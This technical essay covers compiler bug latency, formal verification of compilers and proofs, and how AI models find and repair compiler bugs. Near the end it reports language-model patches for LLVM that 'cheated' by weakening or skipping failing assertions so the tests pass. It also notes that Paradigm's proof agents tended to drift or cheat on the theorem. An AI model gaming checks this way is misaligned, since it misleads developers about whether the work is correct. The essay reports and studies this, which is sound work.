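Bugs that crash the compiler can also stay hidden for years. *Mut4All* (2025) describes one that had been in Clang since version 9.0, undetected for nearly six years. *Bug Histories as Sources of Compiler Fuzzing Mutators* (2025) describes one in GCC that was more than three years old. A fuzzer triggered it by wrapping a function's return value in a call to `__builtin_assoc_barrier()`, which few people would think of doing. Anyone who triggers a crash sees it, so very few people can have triggered these bugs.

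Old bugs can also survive earlier fuzzing. *ClozeMaster* (2026) presents a fuzzer that has a language model fill in gaps in real Rust programs. Its developers checked earlier releases of the Rust compiler for the bugs they had found. Some had been there for over two years, although RustSmith and another fuzzer, Rustlantis, had tested those releases.

### Why a few bugs last so long

A simple model shows how rarity and silence combine. Suppose that N people use a compiler, and that each of them triggers a certain bug r times a day on average. Each time, the person recognises it as a compiler bug with probability d. The discovery rate per day is then

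h = N r d.

If h is small, the chance that nobody discovers the bug on a given day is about 1 − h. If each day is independent of the others, the chance that the bug stays hidden for t days is about (1 − h) multiplied by itself t times, which is very close to

e^(−ht).

The average latency is 1/h days.

Suppose a million people use the compiler, and each triggers the bug once every 30 million days on average. If the bug causes a crash that everyone recognises as a compiler bug, d is 1 and h is 1/30, so the average latency is 30 days. If it causes a miscompilation that people recognise only once in a hundred times, because they usually blame their own code, d is 1/100 and the average latency rises to 3,000 days.

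| Time since introduction | Still hidden if average latency is 30 days | Still hidden if average latency is 3,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 37% | 99% |
| 1 year | 5 in a million | 89% |
| 10 years | Practically none | 30% |

A hundredfold difference in h thus separates bugs that will almost certainly be found within a year from bugs that will probably stay hidden through several releases. In this model, a bug also doesn't become easier to find as it gets older, so one that has stayed hidden for ten years will take another 3,000 days to find, on average.

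The model also suggests why a bug's age need not reflect its severity. On average, people trigger a bug 1/d times before somebody recognises it, whatever N and r are. A bug that very rarely causes a crash can stay hidden for years and then affect only one person, who reports it. A miscompilation that people recognise once in a hundred times will affect programs about a hundred times before somebody recognises it. Vyper's broken lock was an extreme case, because it made no visible difference until somebody attacked a contract.

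Compiler bugs are also found sooner because compilers have so many users. If only 100 people used a program containing the 30-day crash, and triggered it equally rarely, the average latency would be 300,000 days, or more than 800 years, though the crash would also rarely affect them. But software with few users has few people to report any bug, so it depends much more on each of them recognising that something is wrong.

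Bugs in real software have many different discovery rates. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) examines how this affects the reliability of a large system. It applies a formula like the one above to each bug, counting tests instead of days. A single bug's chance of surviving falls very quickly as testing continues, but a large system improves much more slowly. After t tests, the chance that the next test fails is about k/t, where k is a constant, so doubling the testing only halves the failure rate. Adams first measured this pattern in the bug records of IBM's mainframe operating systems.

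After a thousand tests, developers have probably found the bugs that affect one test in ten. Bugs that affect one test in a million are nearly all still there, but they cause few failures. Most of the failures at that point come from bugs that affect roughly one test in a thousand. In general, let ε be the share of tests that a bug affects, and suppose that the number of bugs with a share between ε and ε + dε is (k/ε) dε, which fits Adams's data fairly well. Adding up their contributions after t tests gives

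∫ ε · (k/ε) · e^(−εt) dε = k/t.

So the number of remaining bugs falls only with the logarithm of t, the amount of testing. Each tenfold increase in testing removes about as many bugs as the previous one did, but takes ten times the work.

Anderson (2002), in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, gives the extreme example of a system with a million bugs, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours. The system as a whole fails about once every thousand hours. Someone who tested it for a million hours would find roughly a thousand of the bugs, or 0.1%, and would probably miss the one an attacker had found. Even reported bugs may not be fixed quickly. Anderson cites Adams's finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them.

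### Old bugs and new tools

Every study of latency leaves out the bugs that nobody has found, and these tend to be the ones that stay hidden longest. Suppose a new compiler contains 900 bugs with an average latency of 30 days and 100 with an average latency of 3,000 days. After a year, people will have found practically all of the 900 but only about 11 of the 100. The average latency of the known bugs would be 32 days, while the average for all 1,000 is 327. The rate of discovery would also have fallen from 30 bugs a day to about one a month, so the compiler would look nearly free of bugs even though it still contained 89.

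New tools bias the figures in the opposite direction. Suppose instead that every 30 days developers add one bug with an average latency of 30 days and one with an average latency of 3,000 days. In the long run, the compiler will contain about one bug of the first kind and about 100 of the second at any given time. A new fuzzer that can find both kinds will therefore find mostly old bugs at first. Once it has cleared this backlog, it can find only bugs that developers have added since, so the ages of the bugs it finds will drop sharply.

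Brady and colleagues describe the same effect with human testers. After one team has tested a program until it rarely fails, a new tester often finds several important bugs quickly. The model above treats r as fixed, but a new tester or tool tries different things and so triggers bugs that the previous one rarely triggered.

Shastry's figures probably mix the two situations. SolSmith found some bugs while developers were still reviewing the change that introduced them, and others that were older than SolSmith. The median of 134 days therefore depends partly on when the project began using the tool and how long it had been running. Similarly, earlier methods missed a Rust bug for seven years before the language model Claude found it, but we can't tell from this how long a similar bug would last if developers used such models routinely.

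These biases also make it risky to compare compilers. The median was 134 days for Solidity's miscompilations and 1,079 for Rust's soundness bugs, but this does not show that bugs stay hidden longer in Rust. The Solidity figure includes bugs that developers fixed before any release. Sim and colleagues dated nearly all of the Rust bugs from the first stable release that contained them, so their sample would normally leave out bugs that Rust's developers caught before then. Solidity also had a fuzzer built to look for miscompilations, while the existing fuzzers for Rust's compiler had found none of the soundness bugs in an earlier collection that Sim and colleagues cite.

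## What has mathematical proof caught that testing missed?

Users and fuzzers find a compiler bug only when they trigger it, so a very rare one can last for years. A mathematical proof covers every input, however rare. Developers can prove a compiler correct once for all programs, which makes it a verified compiler. They can also leave the compiler unverified and check each translation it produces, which is called translation validation.

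The best-known verified compiler is CompCert, the C compiler that Airbus adopted. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) dates it to 2005 and counts it among the first major successes in proving large programs correct. CompCert's developers wrote the proof in Rocq, a proof assistant, where people write the argument and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Changing a verified optimisation may mean repairing its proof. That would be a lot of work for LLVM, which changes every day, so its developers use a translation validator called Alive2.

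### What a correct translation means

Both methods need an exact definition of "correct". The source and the compiled program don't have to behave identically, because undefined behaviour leaves the compiler free to choose. The usual requirement is that every behaviour of the output is one that the source allows. If B(P) is the set of possible behaviours of program P, then

B(output) ⊆ B(source).

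A verified compiler comes with a proof that, for every source program it translates, the compiled code behaves as the source specifies. A translation validator tries to prove this for a single source program and its compiled output.

The technical name for this relation is refinement. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define it for LLVM's intermediate representation with three rules, which must hold for every input:

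- If the source does something like dividing by zero, the output may do anything at all.
- If the source returns "poison", LLVM's term for a meaningless result such as a forbidden overflow, the output may return any value, but it must not do anything like dividing by zero.
- If the source returns an ordinary value, the output must return the same value, again without undefined behaviour.

Suppose that a developer wants LLVM to make this replacement, which saves an instruction:

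```
before:  %n = sub i8 0, %x
         %r = icmp slt i8 %n, 0
after:   %r = icmp sgt i8 %x, 0
```

The first version calculates −x and tests whether the result is less than 0. The second tests whether x is greater than 0. In ordinary arithmetic these tests are equivalent, but `i8` means an 8-bit number, which can only hold values from −128 to 127.

Alive2 would translate both versions into logical formulas and pass them to a solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of conditions. Here the solver has to find an x for which

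(0 − x < 0) ≠ (x > 0).

The two versions give different results for exactly one 8-bit value, x = −128. The first checks whether 0 − x is less than 0. Here 0 − x is 128, which doesn't fit in 8 bits and wraps round to −128, so the first version returns true. The second checks whether x is greater than 0, so it returns false. A tester could try all 256 8-bit values, but with 32-bit numbers only one value in 4.3 billion fails, and random tests would almost certainly miss it.

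If the first line said `sub nsw`, the replacement would be correct. `nsw` makes the result poison when the subtraction overflows, so the new version could return anything for −128. The reverse replacement would be wrong, because `x > 0` has an ordinary answer for −128 and the subtraction doesn't. Compiler developers have to get details like this right for thousands of rules.

### Csmith against CompCert

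Yang and colleagues tested CompCert with the same random C programs that they used on GCC and LLVM. They found wrong code, but it came from the front end, which the proof did not cover at the time. This function set off one of the bugs:

```
int bar(unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }
```

The expression `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, and −1 is less than both, so the function should always return 1. When CompCert compiled it for PowerPC processors, it returned 0. CompCert had treated the numbers as unsigned, which turned −1 into 4,294,967,295. Five more bugs were of the same kind. Partly because of these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover C's automatic conversions between number types.

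A different fault came from the proof's description of the processor. A function with a lot of local data needed to move the stack pointer down by 44,432 bytes, but the PowerPC instruction holds only a 16-bit number, which can't go below −32,768. The description omitted this limit because CompCert relied on the assembler, the next tool in the chain, to catch numbers that were too large. CompCert therefore met its specification even though it produced an instruction that can't be encoded.

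Csmith found no wrong code in CompCert's verified optimisation passes. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, it could no longer find wrong code anywhere in the development version of CompCert, though it had found some in every other compiler in the study. This is strong evidence for verification, but it covers only the parts of C that Csmith could generate.

Yang and colleagues did not expect proof to help much with ordinary compilers. Many miscompilations come from faulty safety checks, and they thought "current and future automated program-verification tools" could not catch these faults because nobody had written down precisely what the checks should be. Researchers have since written much of this down for LLVM.

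### How LLVM's developers use Alive2

In a 2021 paper, Alive2's developers reported finding 47 new bugs by running it on LLVM's own unit tests, which LLVM was already passing. Many of these tests compare the optimiser's output with what a developer expected, so a test can pass a wrong translation if the developer expected it. The project also led to eight changes to the LLVM manual that defines the intermediate representation.

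Compiler engineers can paste a function into Alive2's website, with and without an optimisation, and get either a proof that the optimisation is correct or a counterexample. More than 600 reports on LLVM's bug tracker link to the site, according to Regehr and Livinskii's *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*. Developers also use it to check proposed optimisations before accepting them. It is hard to say how much harm this prevents. In the Debian experiment, none of the compiler bugs found with Alive, Alive2's predecessor, made a package fail its tests.

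A validator can have bugs too. If Alive2 reports a false error, an engineer who looks into it will notice. A missed alarm is much harder to detect, because Alive2 accepts the wrong translation and there is no report to investigate. To look for missed alarms, Regehr and Livinskii needed pairs of functions that definitely behave differently, and LLVM makes too few mistakes to supply them.

They therefore modified YARPGen, the random program generator, to write a valid function and then change it slightly, keeping it valid. They compiled and ran both versions, and kept the pair only if the results differed for some input. Alive2 should reject every such pair.

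The researchers also tested Alive2 unintentionally, through Minotaur, an experimental optimiser that looks for more efficient ways to calculate each value in a program. Minotaur tries a huge number of candidates, nearly all of them wrong, and relies on Alive2 to reject the wrong ones. If Alive2 accepted a wrong one, Minotaur would miscompile the program. The researchers regularly use Minotaur to build large open-source programs and then run those programs' tests, so they had a fair chance of noticing such a mistake.

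The two methods found "not much". Regehr still suspects that Alive2 misses some errors, most likely in features that neither YARPGen nor Minotaur exercises well, such as the attributes programmers can attach to functions.

Alive2 also has limits that its users know about. Liao and colleagues list three:

- The solver can run out of time on long functions, large numbers or difficult operations such as division.
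- Alive2 checks one size of number at a time, and a rule that holds for one size may fail for another. For example, x + x is always 0 for one-bit numbers but not for two-bit ones.
- It replaces a loop with a fixed number of copies of the loop's body. If it makes eight copies, it will miss an error that appears on the ninth pass.

Unsupported features leave further gaps, like the one that made smtgcc, a similar tool for GCC, miss an old miscompilation.

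### A proved rule that was still wrong

A solver would have rejected the Solidity rule with the swapped arguments almost immediately, since it fails for most values of X. But Shastry also blames some miscompilations on rules that were formally verified, and correct in theory, but wrong in practice because they ignored side effects. Multiplication by zero shows how this can happen:

```
mul(X, 0)     becomes   0
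mul(f(), 0)   becomes   0
```

The first line is true for every number X, and a solver can prove it. The second line calls a function, `f()`, and the product is 0 whatever number the function returns. But if `f` also records a payment in the contract's storage, deleting the call means the payment is not recorded. Solidity's optimiser may remove a call like this only if the function has no side effects.

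The proof of such a rule is sound, but it is about numbers, while the optimiser applies the rule to pieces of program. This kind of mistake can happen whenever developers prove a rule by itself and then hand-write the code that applies it. A validator that checks the compiler's actual output would catch the error, provided its model includes storage.

### The code underneath a proved zlib

In 2026 ten AI agents wrote a version of the compression library zlib in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems covers any data smaller than a gigabyte:

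decompress(compress(data)) = data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library. The blogger gave the code to an agent running Claude, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not know the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 malicious files by hand, modelled on known attacks on zlib. It found no memory errors in the verified code in more than 105 million runs.

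It did find two bugs in code that the proofs did not cover. One was in the part that opens ZIP archives, which had no theorems. That code used the size stated in a file's header without checking it, so a 156-byte file whose header listed a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash.

The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every Lean program. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, and it calculated that sum with 64-bit numbers. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest possible value, the sum wrapped round to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read far more into them. Every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026 had this bug. Any proof about a Lean program assumes that the runtime works.

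The theorem is also weaker than it seems. It would hold even if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged. Showing that the library actually compresses data, or produces files that other programs can open, requires other theorems or ordinary tests.

The boundary between proved and unproved code can be unclear to users. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* reported five vulnerabilities in a family of cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, the company it calls CE Labs. Cryspen replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* explains that the libraries combine verified code with hand-written, unverified code that lets other programs use it. Cryspen adds that even the verified C code depends on the C compiler being correct. Programmers who install such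 a library get both the verified and unverified code, so Cryspen's defence offers them limited reassurance.

Even the software that checks proofs can be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, present in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, that made Lean mark a tiny, bogus proof of the theorem as checked. Anthropic's genuine Lean proof is 13 million lines long. Differential testing is one defence here too. In a presentation, Lean (2026) recommends checking proofs with several independently written kernels, the programs that verify each proof, because a disagreement between them exposes bugs that no single kernel would reveal.

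### Language models as proof writers

Proof assistants can handle loops and numbers of any size, which Alive2 struggles with, but writing the proofs takes experts a lot of work. According to Liao and colleagues, a proof often needs ten times as much code as the program. Their tool, Trivet, uses a language model to do most of this work and Lean to check the result.

Trivet receives a piece of LLVM code before and after an optimisation, and works in two directions at once:

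1. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, writes the theorem that the new code refines the old.
2. It splits the proof into cases. If the source has undefined behaviour, the case is usually trivial, and the program completes it automatically.
3. The language model fills in the remaining gaps, using Lean's error messages to correct its attempts.
4. Meanwhile, the model also proposes inputs for which the optimisation might fail. Trivet turns each one into a proof that the optimisation is wrong, and Lean checks that too.

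Trivet stops when Lean accepts a proof either way. The model may not change the theorem, add axioms or leave a gap marked with Lean's placeholder `sorry`. Without these rules, the model could succeed by proving something easier.

| Optimisations tested | Number | Settled by Trivet |
|---|---|---|
| No loops, fixed number size | 60 | 60 |
| No loops, any number size | 60 | 60 |
| Simple kinds of loop | 28 | 27 |

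Half of the 148 optimisations were correct, and Trivet proved all of those, including ten on which Alive2 ran out of time. Without automatic splitting into cases, the model completed 26 fewer proofs. On the proofs it could complete either way, splitting cut the average cost by 88%.

These results show that a model can settle questions that a solver can't. But the researchers chose the examples, so the results don't show how many unknown bugs Trivet would find in LLVM. The proofs also assume that the Lean description of LLVM's instructions is accurate.

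### Proofs about compiled code

Another way to deal with compiler bugs is to prove properties of the machine code itself, so that it no longer matters whether the compiler was right. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem did this for 123 open-source libraries, all of which were already in OSS-Fuzz.

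A fuzz test is a small program that passes some input to a library and fails if anything crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 such tests into theorems about all inputs under 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs assume a simplified computer with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a model of how Linux behaves. The program must run as a single thread and include all its libraries in one file. The model doesn't cover faulty hardware.

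OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or more than 30 per instruction. Anthropic says the work took a few weeks. People won't read these proofs, and don't need to, as long as the proof checker's kernel works and the theorem states the right property.

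While trying to prove that the libraries could not crash, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. These bugs were in the libraries, not the compiler. But a miscompilation that made one of these programs crash would also have blocked the proof, since the theorem is about the compiled code. A miscompilation that only produced a wrong answer could have gone undetected unless an assertion checked that answer.

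The theorem also applies only to the RISC-V file that Claude analysed. Most people run these libraries on PCs or phones, which use separately compiled versions that may have different bugs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a project for ordinary PC processors, whose instructions are much harder to model than RISC-V instructions. The project has proved how one complete Linux program behaves, including its built-in standard C library.

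In a few cases, Anthropic's project covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published zlib standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of how Python behaves. To check the description, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the remaining differences were known special cases. The team needed this differential testing because the proof shows only that the interpreter matches the description, and the description might be wrong.

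### An AI-written compiler with a proof

*Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*, by the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm, describes the most direct successor to CompCert. Paradigm had AI agents write the back end of a new Solidity compiler, Solidus, in Lean and prove it correct. No person wrote or read any of the code. The work took more than 1,700 hours of agent time, which would cost about $150,000 at list prices.

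The back end translates Yul, Solidity's intermediate representation, into instructions for Ethereum's virtual machine. The theorem is that every program it produces gives the same outputs as the Yul original for all inputs. The theorem doesn't cover memory layout or gas, the fee Ethereum charges for each step. When a contract calls another, the proof assumes only that the other contract is deterministic. The proof also relies on existing formal descriptions of Yul and the virtual machine, which the team modified slightly.

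A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy this theorem too, because it would never produce a wrong program. Paradigm therefore uses a hidden set of tests to check that Solidus accepts the programs it should. The programs Solidus produces are almost three times as long as those from the ordinary Solidity compiler, and Paradigm warns that Solidus isn't ready for real use.

People still had to decide what to prove. The theorem changed during the work, and someone had to judge whether each change was a reasonable correction or a way of making the problem easier. Paradigm found that agents left to decide this tended to drift or cheat. The agents also spent days trying to prove that the two programs matched in every possible state of the outside world. A person then suggested a stronger claim that was easier to prove: the programs match however the outside world behaves, as long as it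 gives both the same replies.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that this is now the general pattern and that, as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the right statement, model and assumptions. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with those choices, but Paradigm's experience supports their argument, as does a case from the blockchain developer Category Labs. In *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, Category Labs engineers describe finding a flaw in a payment rule while trying to prove that it worked. The rule was still only a written design, so there was no program to test. They later had to prove separately that the finished C++ function matched their model.

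Solidity has no formal specification apart from what its existing compiler does, so Paradigm's agents wrote one for Solidus. The firm expects the specification to contain many mistakes and has opened a public contest to find them. Players score points by submitting a program for which the new specification and the existing compiler give different results. Software tests each submission, and an AI agent corrects the specification or refers the case to a person.

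## What do AI models find when they read a compiler's source?

Fuzzers and translation validators check a compiler's output, so people can use them without reading the compiler's source. Few people could read all of that source. *LLVM-Bench* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts LLVM at about 159,000 files and 53 million lines. In 2026, language models became good enough at reading code to search this source for mistakes directly.

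Csmith found the LLVM bug that shortened `(x == 0) || (x < -3)` to `x < -3` by generating programs until LLVM compiled one incorrectly. Someone reading LLVM's source could instead notice the unsigned comparison, suspect that it goes wrong for negative numbers, and test it with a short program using 0 and −3.

A suspected bug in the source is only an opinion until there is a program that triggers it, so that anyone can reproduce the failure. Anthropic describes its model Claude Opus 4.6 as working in a similar way. The model studies past fixes to find similar mistakes that nobody has corrected, or reads a piece of logic and works out which input would break it.

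### From an unread fuzzer to fifty readers

In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, Lebar (2026) describes trying both methods. Lebar, who had spent a decade working on compilers for machine learning, wrote a fuzzer for LLVM in January 2026 with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The fuzzer found five bugs in one optimisation pass in a few weeks. It then found new bugs more slowly, as fuzzers do, and Lebar lost interest.

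In mid-May Lebar tried again with ptxas, NVIDIA's low-level compiler for its graphics chips, and expected a handful of bugs at most. Because ptxas is closed source, Lebar could not fix a bug to stop the fuzzer from finding it again, or test a single pass on its own. But after three days Lebar had 40 programs that ptxas miscompiled, and a week later about 80. Some probably shared a cause, and many could be reduced to fairly ordinary-looking sequences of instructions.

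Lebar attributes the improvement to a newer model, ChatGPT 5.5 instead of 5.2. The model wrote the whole fuzzer, and Lebar read none of the code. The model also chose the instructions to test, shrank each failing program and changed the fuzzer after each discovery so that it would not keep finding the same bug. The model ran unattended while Lebar slept.

Nobody had read this fuzzer's code, but people can check its results without trusting it, by compiling one of the 40 programs and running it. The weak point is that the model also classified which programs were free of undefined behaviour, and a mistake there would make a correct compiler look faulty.

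The same technique worked about as well on the part of LLVM that generates code for AMD's graphics chips. When both fuzzers slowed down, Lebar asked Claude to read LLVM's source instead, with 50 agents working at a time.

| | AI-written fuzzers | Agents reading LLVM's source |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 40 failing programs in three days for ptxas, later hours per find | One report every four minutes for AMD chips, almost two a minute for PC processors |
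| Evidence | A program that the compiler gets wrong | A model's judgement, which is sometimes mistaken |
| Average severity | Higher | Lower |
| Cost | About $1,000 for a few days at pay-per-use prices | More than $10,000 in a few hours |

The agents were still reporting possible bugs at the same pace when Lebar stopped them. Lebar had checked only about 30 reports, roughly a fifth of those for PC processors, and doesn't say how many were false alarms. With "hundreds of plausible bugs" in total, each report probably cost less than $100. Csmith's developers estimated up to $1,000 per bug, but their figure included salaries, while Lebar's leaves out the time it will take to check the reports.

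The day after Lebar's article appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 and a new mode for its coding tool. In an update on 1 June, Lebar wrote that the two together were much better at filtering out minor bugs, and that each bug of medium or high severity now cost perhaps a fifth as much to find, "with very large error bars".

Given enough money, Lebar would now skip the fuzzer and have a model read the compiler's source. That wouldn't work the same way for ptxas, because Lebar has only the compiled program. But Lebar suspects that a model with a large enough budget could find bugs by reading the program's assembly code.

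### One store that became two

Lebar thinks one of the 30 reports could have justified the whole bill. It described a case in which LLVM turns an atomic store into two ordinary ones. An atomic store writes a value to memory in a single step, so other threads see either the old value or the new one.

Suppose a program increments a 64-bit counter from 4,294,967,295 to 4,294,967,296. The lower 32 bits change from all ones to all zeros, and the upper 32 bits change from 0 to 1. If the compiler splits the store into two writes, a thread that reads the counter between them gets 0 if the lower half was written first, or 8,589,934,591 if the upper half was. The counter is correct again after the second write.

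Lebar thinks this kind of change is harmless 99% of the time and corrupts data the rest. It resembles the Go bug that Cloudflare tracked down, which occurred only when an interruption fell between two additions.

A fuzzer would be unlikely to find this bug. The program always gives the right answer with a single thread, and comparing outputs is unreliable with several, so Csmith and its successors avoid multithreaded programs. In a 2023 conference talk about Google's JavaScript fuzzer, Groß and Smith also said that concurrency bugs remain hard to find by fuzzing. Someone who reads the source doesn't depend on timing, and might only need to notice that a rule for splitting large stores never checks whether the store is atomic.

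### Fuzzilli and BigSleep

Lebar ran the two methods one after the other, and partly on different compilers, whereas Google runs both on the same code every day. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares the two methods' results on V8, the part of Chrome that compiles and runs JavaScript.

Fuzzilli, a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines, runs continuously on many machines and usually starts testing a change within a few hours. BigSleep, which uses a language model, runs once a day. It reviews the latest changes to the source and writes a test program for any bug it finds. Both send their results to the same system, which sorts crashes and files reports in Chrome's bug tracker. Groß counted the reports from April to September 2026:

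| Reports counted | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Vulnerabilities only | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without known duplicates or intended behaviour | 37 | 45 |

The lead switches between BigSleep and Fuzzilli with each row. Many of BigSleep's early reports described real configuration mistakes that had little effect on security, such as a faulty mechanism for blocking unsafe settings. Many of Fuzzilli's were duplicates that the system had failed to recognise. One bug in May produced two crashes with slightly different traces, so it got two reports. When a developer fixed the first, the second closed automatically the same day. Groß calls the final result roughly a tie, with a small advantage for BigSleep.

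In the bug tracker, the two tools' vulnerabilities overlapped by 25%. If that means a quarter of the distinct vulnerabilities, both tools found about 16, BigSleep alone found about 29 and Fuzzilli alone about 21. Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate the overlap. One reason is presumably that once developers fix a bug one tool found, the other can no longer find it. Groß therefore ran separate experiments to see how many of the vulnerabilities reported since 2023 both tools could find, and these put the overlap at about 60%.

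Even on the higher estimate, about 40% of the vulnerabilities could be found by one tool but not the other, so Groß recommends using both. BigSleep seems better suited to bugs like the configuration mistakes, because a setting that fails to block something doesn't necessarily make a program crash. Groß did not compare costs, because Google has not tuned either tool to find bugs cheaply.

This is a strong result for the language model. When the 2024 version of Big Sleep found a vulnerability in the database SQLite, its developers thought a fuzzer made for the target would do at least as well, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*. Fuzzilli is such a fuzzer. However, the comparison covers security holes, most of which probably came to light through a crash, so it is weak evidence about miscompilations that only produce a wrong answer.

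### Looking for broken rules

Some compiler bugs, such as Rust's soundness bugs, don't cause a crash or a wrong answer in any ordinary program. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. The researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

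In *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, Faisal (2026) names code review and informal proof as the two most successful methods. In code review, the model reads the source and looks for flaws. In an informal proof, it tries to argue that the program always keeps a certain rule, and there may be a bug wherever the argument fails. Rocq's kernel checks formal proofs, but no proof checker examines an informal argument, so completing one guarantees little. However, a failed argument can lead to a counterexample that people can run.

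The researchers tested the methods on 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed. Code review found 11 of them and informal proofs found 8. When the researchers told the model which rules the code should obey, informal proofs found all 21. This suggests that much of the difficulty is working out what the code is supposed to do, though rules chosen with a known bug in mind may also have helped the model locate it. The same runs turned up 316 other bugs, of which 189 were already fixed or known and 127 were left to report.

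Anthropic also asked Claude to prove that safe Rust, the language without its `unsafe` keyword, can't misuse memory. Claude produced several dozen counterexamples. One is a five-line program with a two-dimensional array that holds a boxed integer, meaning an integer in its own separately reserved piece of memory. The program asks for a reference to one element, which takes two index numbers, and the trouble is in how it calculates the second:

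1. The program uses the first index to select an inner array.
2. While calculating the second index, it moves that inner array out and discards it, which frees the integer's memory.
3. It completes the reference, which now points to freed memory.

Rust's borrow checker, the part of the compiler that should forbid this, did not connect the second step with the reference. Rust contributors used bisection to trace the fault to a development build of 23 April 2019, which turned on a more flexible way of deciding how long a reference lasts. The bug report dates from 4 August 2026, about 2,660 days later, which is roughly two and a half times the median latency that Sim, Ryu and Hong measured for Rust's soundness bugs.

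The same technique uncovered more than 100 soundness bugs in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs are safe to run inside the kernel. The borrow checker does a similar job, and the rule for both is easy to state: they must never accept an unsafe program.

### More reports than people can check

Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, is not a Rust expert, so he asked developers who knew the language to check the counterexample before he reported it. He held back a batch of other candidates until someone could check them too. The Rust bug, one of about 178 similar soundness issues, was still open on 3 December.

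Other projects have had less considerate reporters. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, writes that reports to QEMU, a program that emulates other computers, began to rise sharply around March 2026. One person filed 120 seemingly valid issues within a few minutes. The reports have also become more plausible and much longer. One was nearly 4,000 words long and included a test program. A developer had to read for a while to work out that the bug makes QEMU stop if it gets corrupted data while receiving a running virtual machine from another computer. Bennée could not tell whether this was serious and thought an expert in that part of QEMU would have to look.

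The problem with AI bug reports used to be fabrication. The data-transfer tool curl received reports about nonexistent functions, with invented debugging sessions as evidence, and in February 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports. Stenberg (2026) acknowledges in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that the quality has since improved a lot, but this has not saved curl's developers any time. Each report takes hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer. Fixing a confirmed bug is usually quick.

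Many of the reports describe the same bugs. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* quotes Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, calling the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same things with the same tools. Such duplicates at least suggest that a bug is real, but they may also mean that people who use the same model will miss the same bugs, as people who use the same fuzzer do.

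Even a real, new bug may not be worth the time. In *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, Keles (2026), who researches software testing, describes filing more than 500 bug reports in a month after personally checking as many as possible. Keles still wondered how important the bugs could be "if billions of people haven't hit these cases". The Debian experiment partly supports this doubt, since few known miscompilations affected any of its packages. But Lebar's atomic store is a reason to read such reports before dismissing them.

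### Patches that pass the tests

Compiler bugs tend to be harder to repair than curl's. Tian and colleagues count about 30,000 unresolved issues in LLVM's tracker. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the repairs LLVM's own developers first submitted needed further correction after review.

Zheng and colleagues gave language models 229 recent bugs from the middle part of LLVM, where most optimisation happens. Each came with a small program that triggered it. The models could read the source, pause the compiler to inspect it, edit it and run the tests. An active LLVM developer then read every patch that had passed. GPT 5, a model from 2025, did best:

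| GPT 5's patches, as a share of all bugs | Crashes | Miscompilations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 56.9% | 39.1% | 51.5% |
| Valid according to the expert | 18.1% | 24.6% | 20.1% |

An attempt took about 16 minutes and cost 59 cents on average. But more than 60% of the patches that passed were invalid. Some disabled the faulty optimisation more widely than necessary, or worked only for the example in the bug report. Others "cheated", in the researchers' word, on crashes from failed assertions by changing the assertion's condition or making the function return before reaching it.

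Zheng and colleagues expect shortcuts in a compiler to leave programs correct but slower. This seems too optimistic when the shortcut is a patch that disables an assertion, which could turn a crash into a miscompilation.

Patches for miscompilations passed less often than patches for crashes, but a larger share of those that passed were valid (63% versus 32%). This may be partly because the researchers checked miscompilation patches with Alive2, which covers many inputs at once and is harder to satisfy with a trick.

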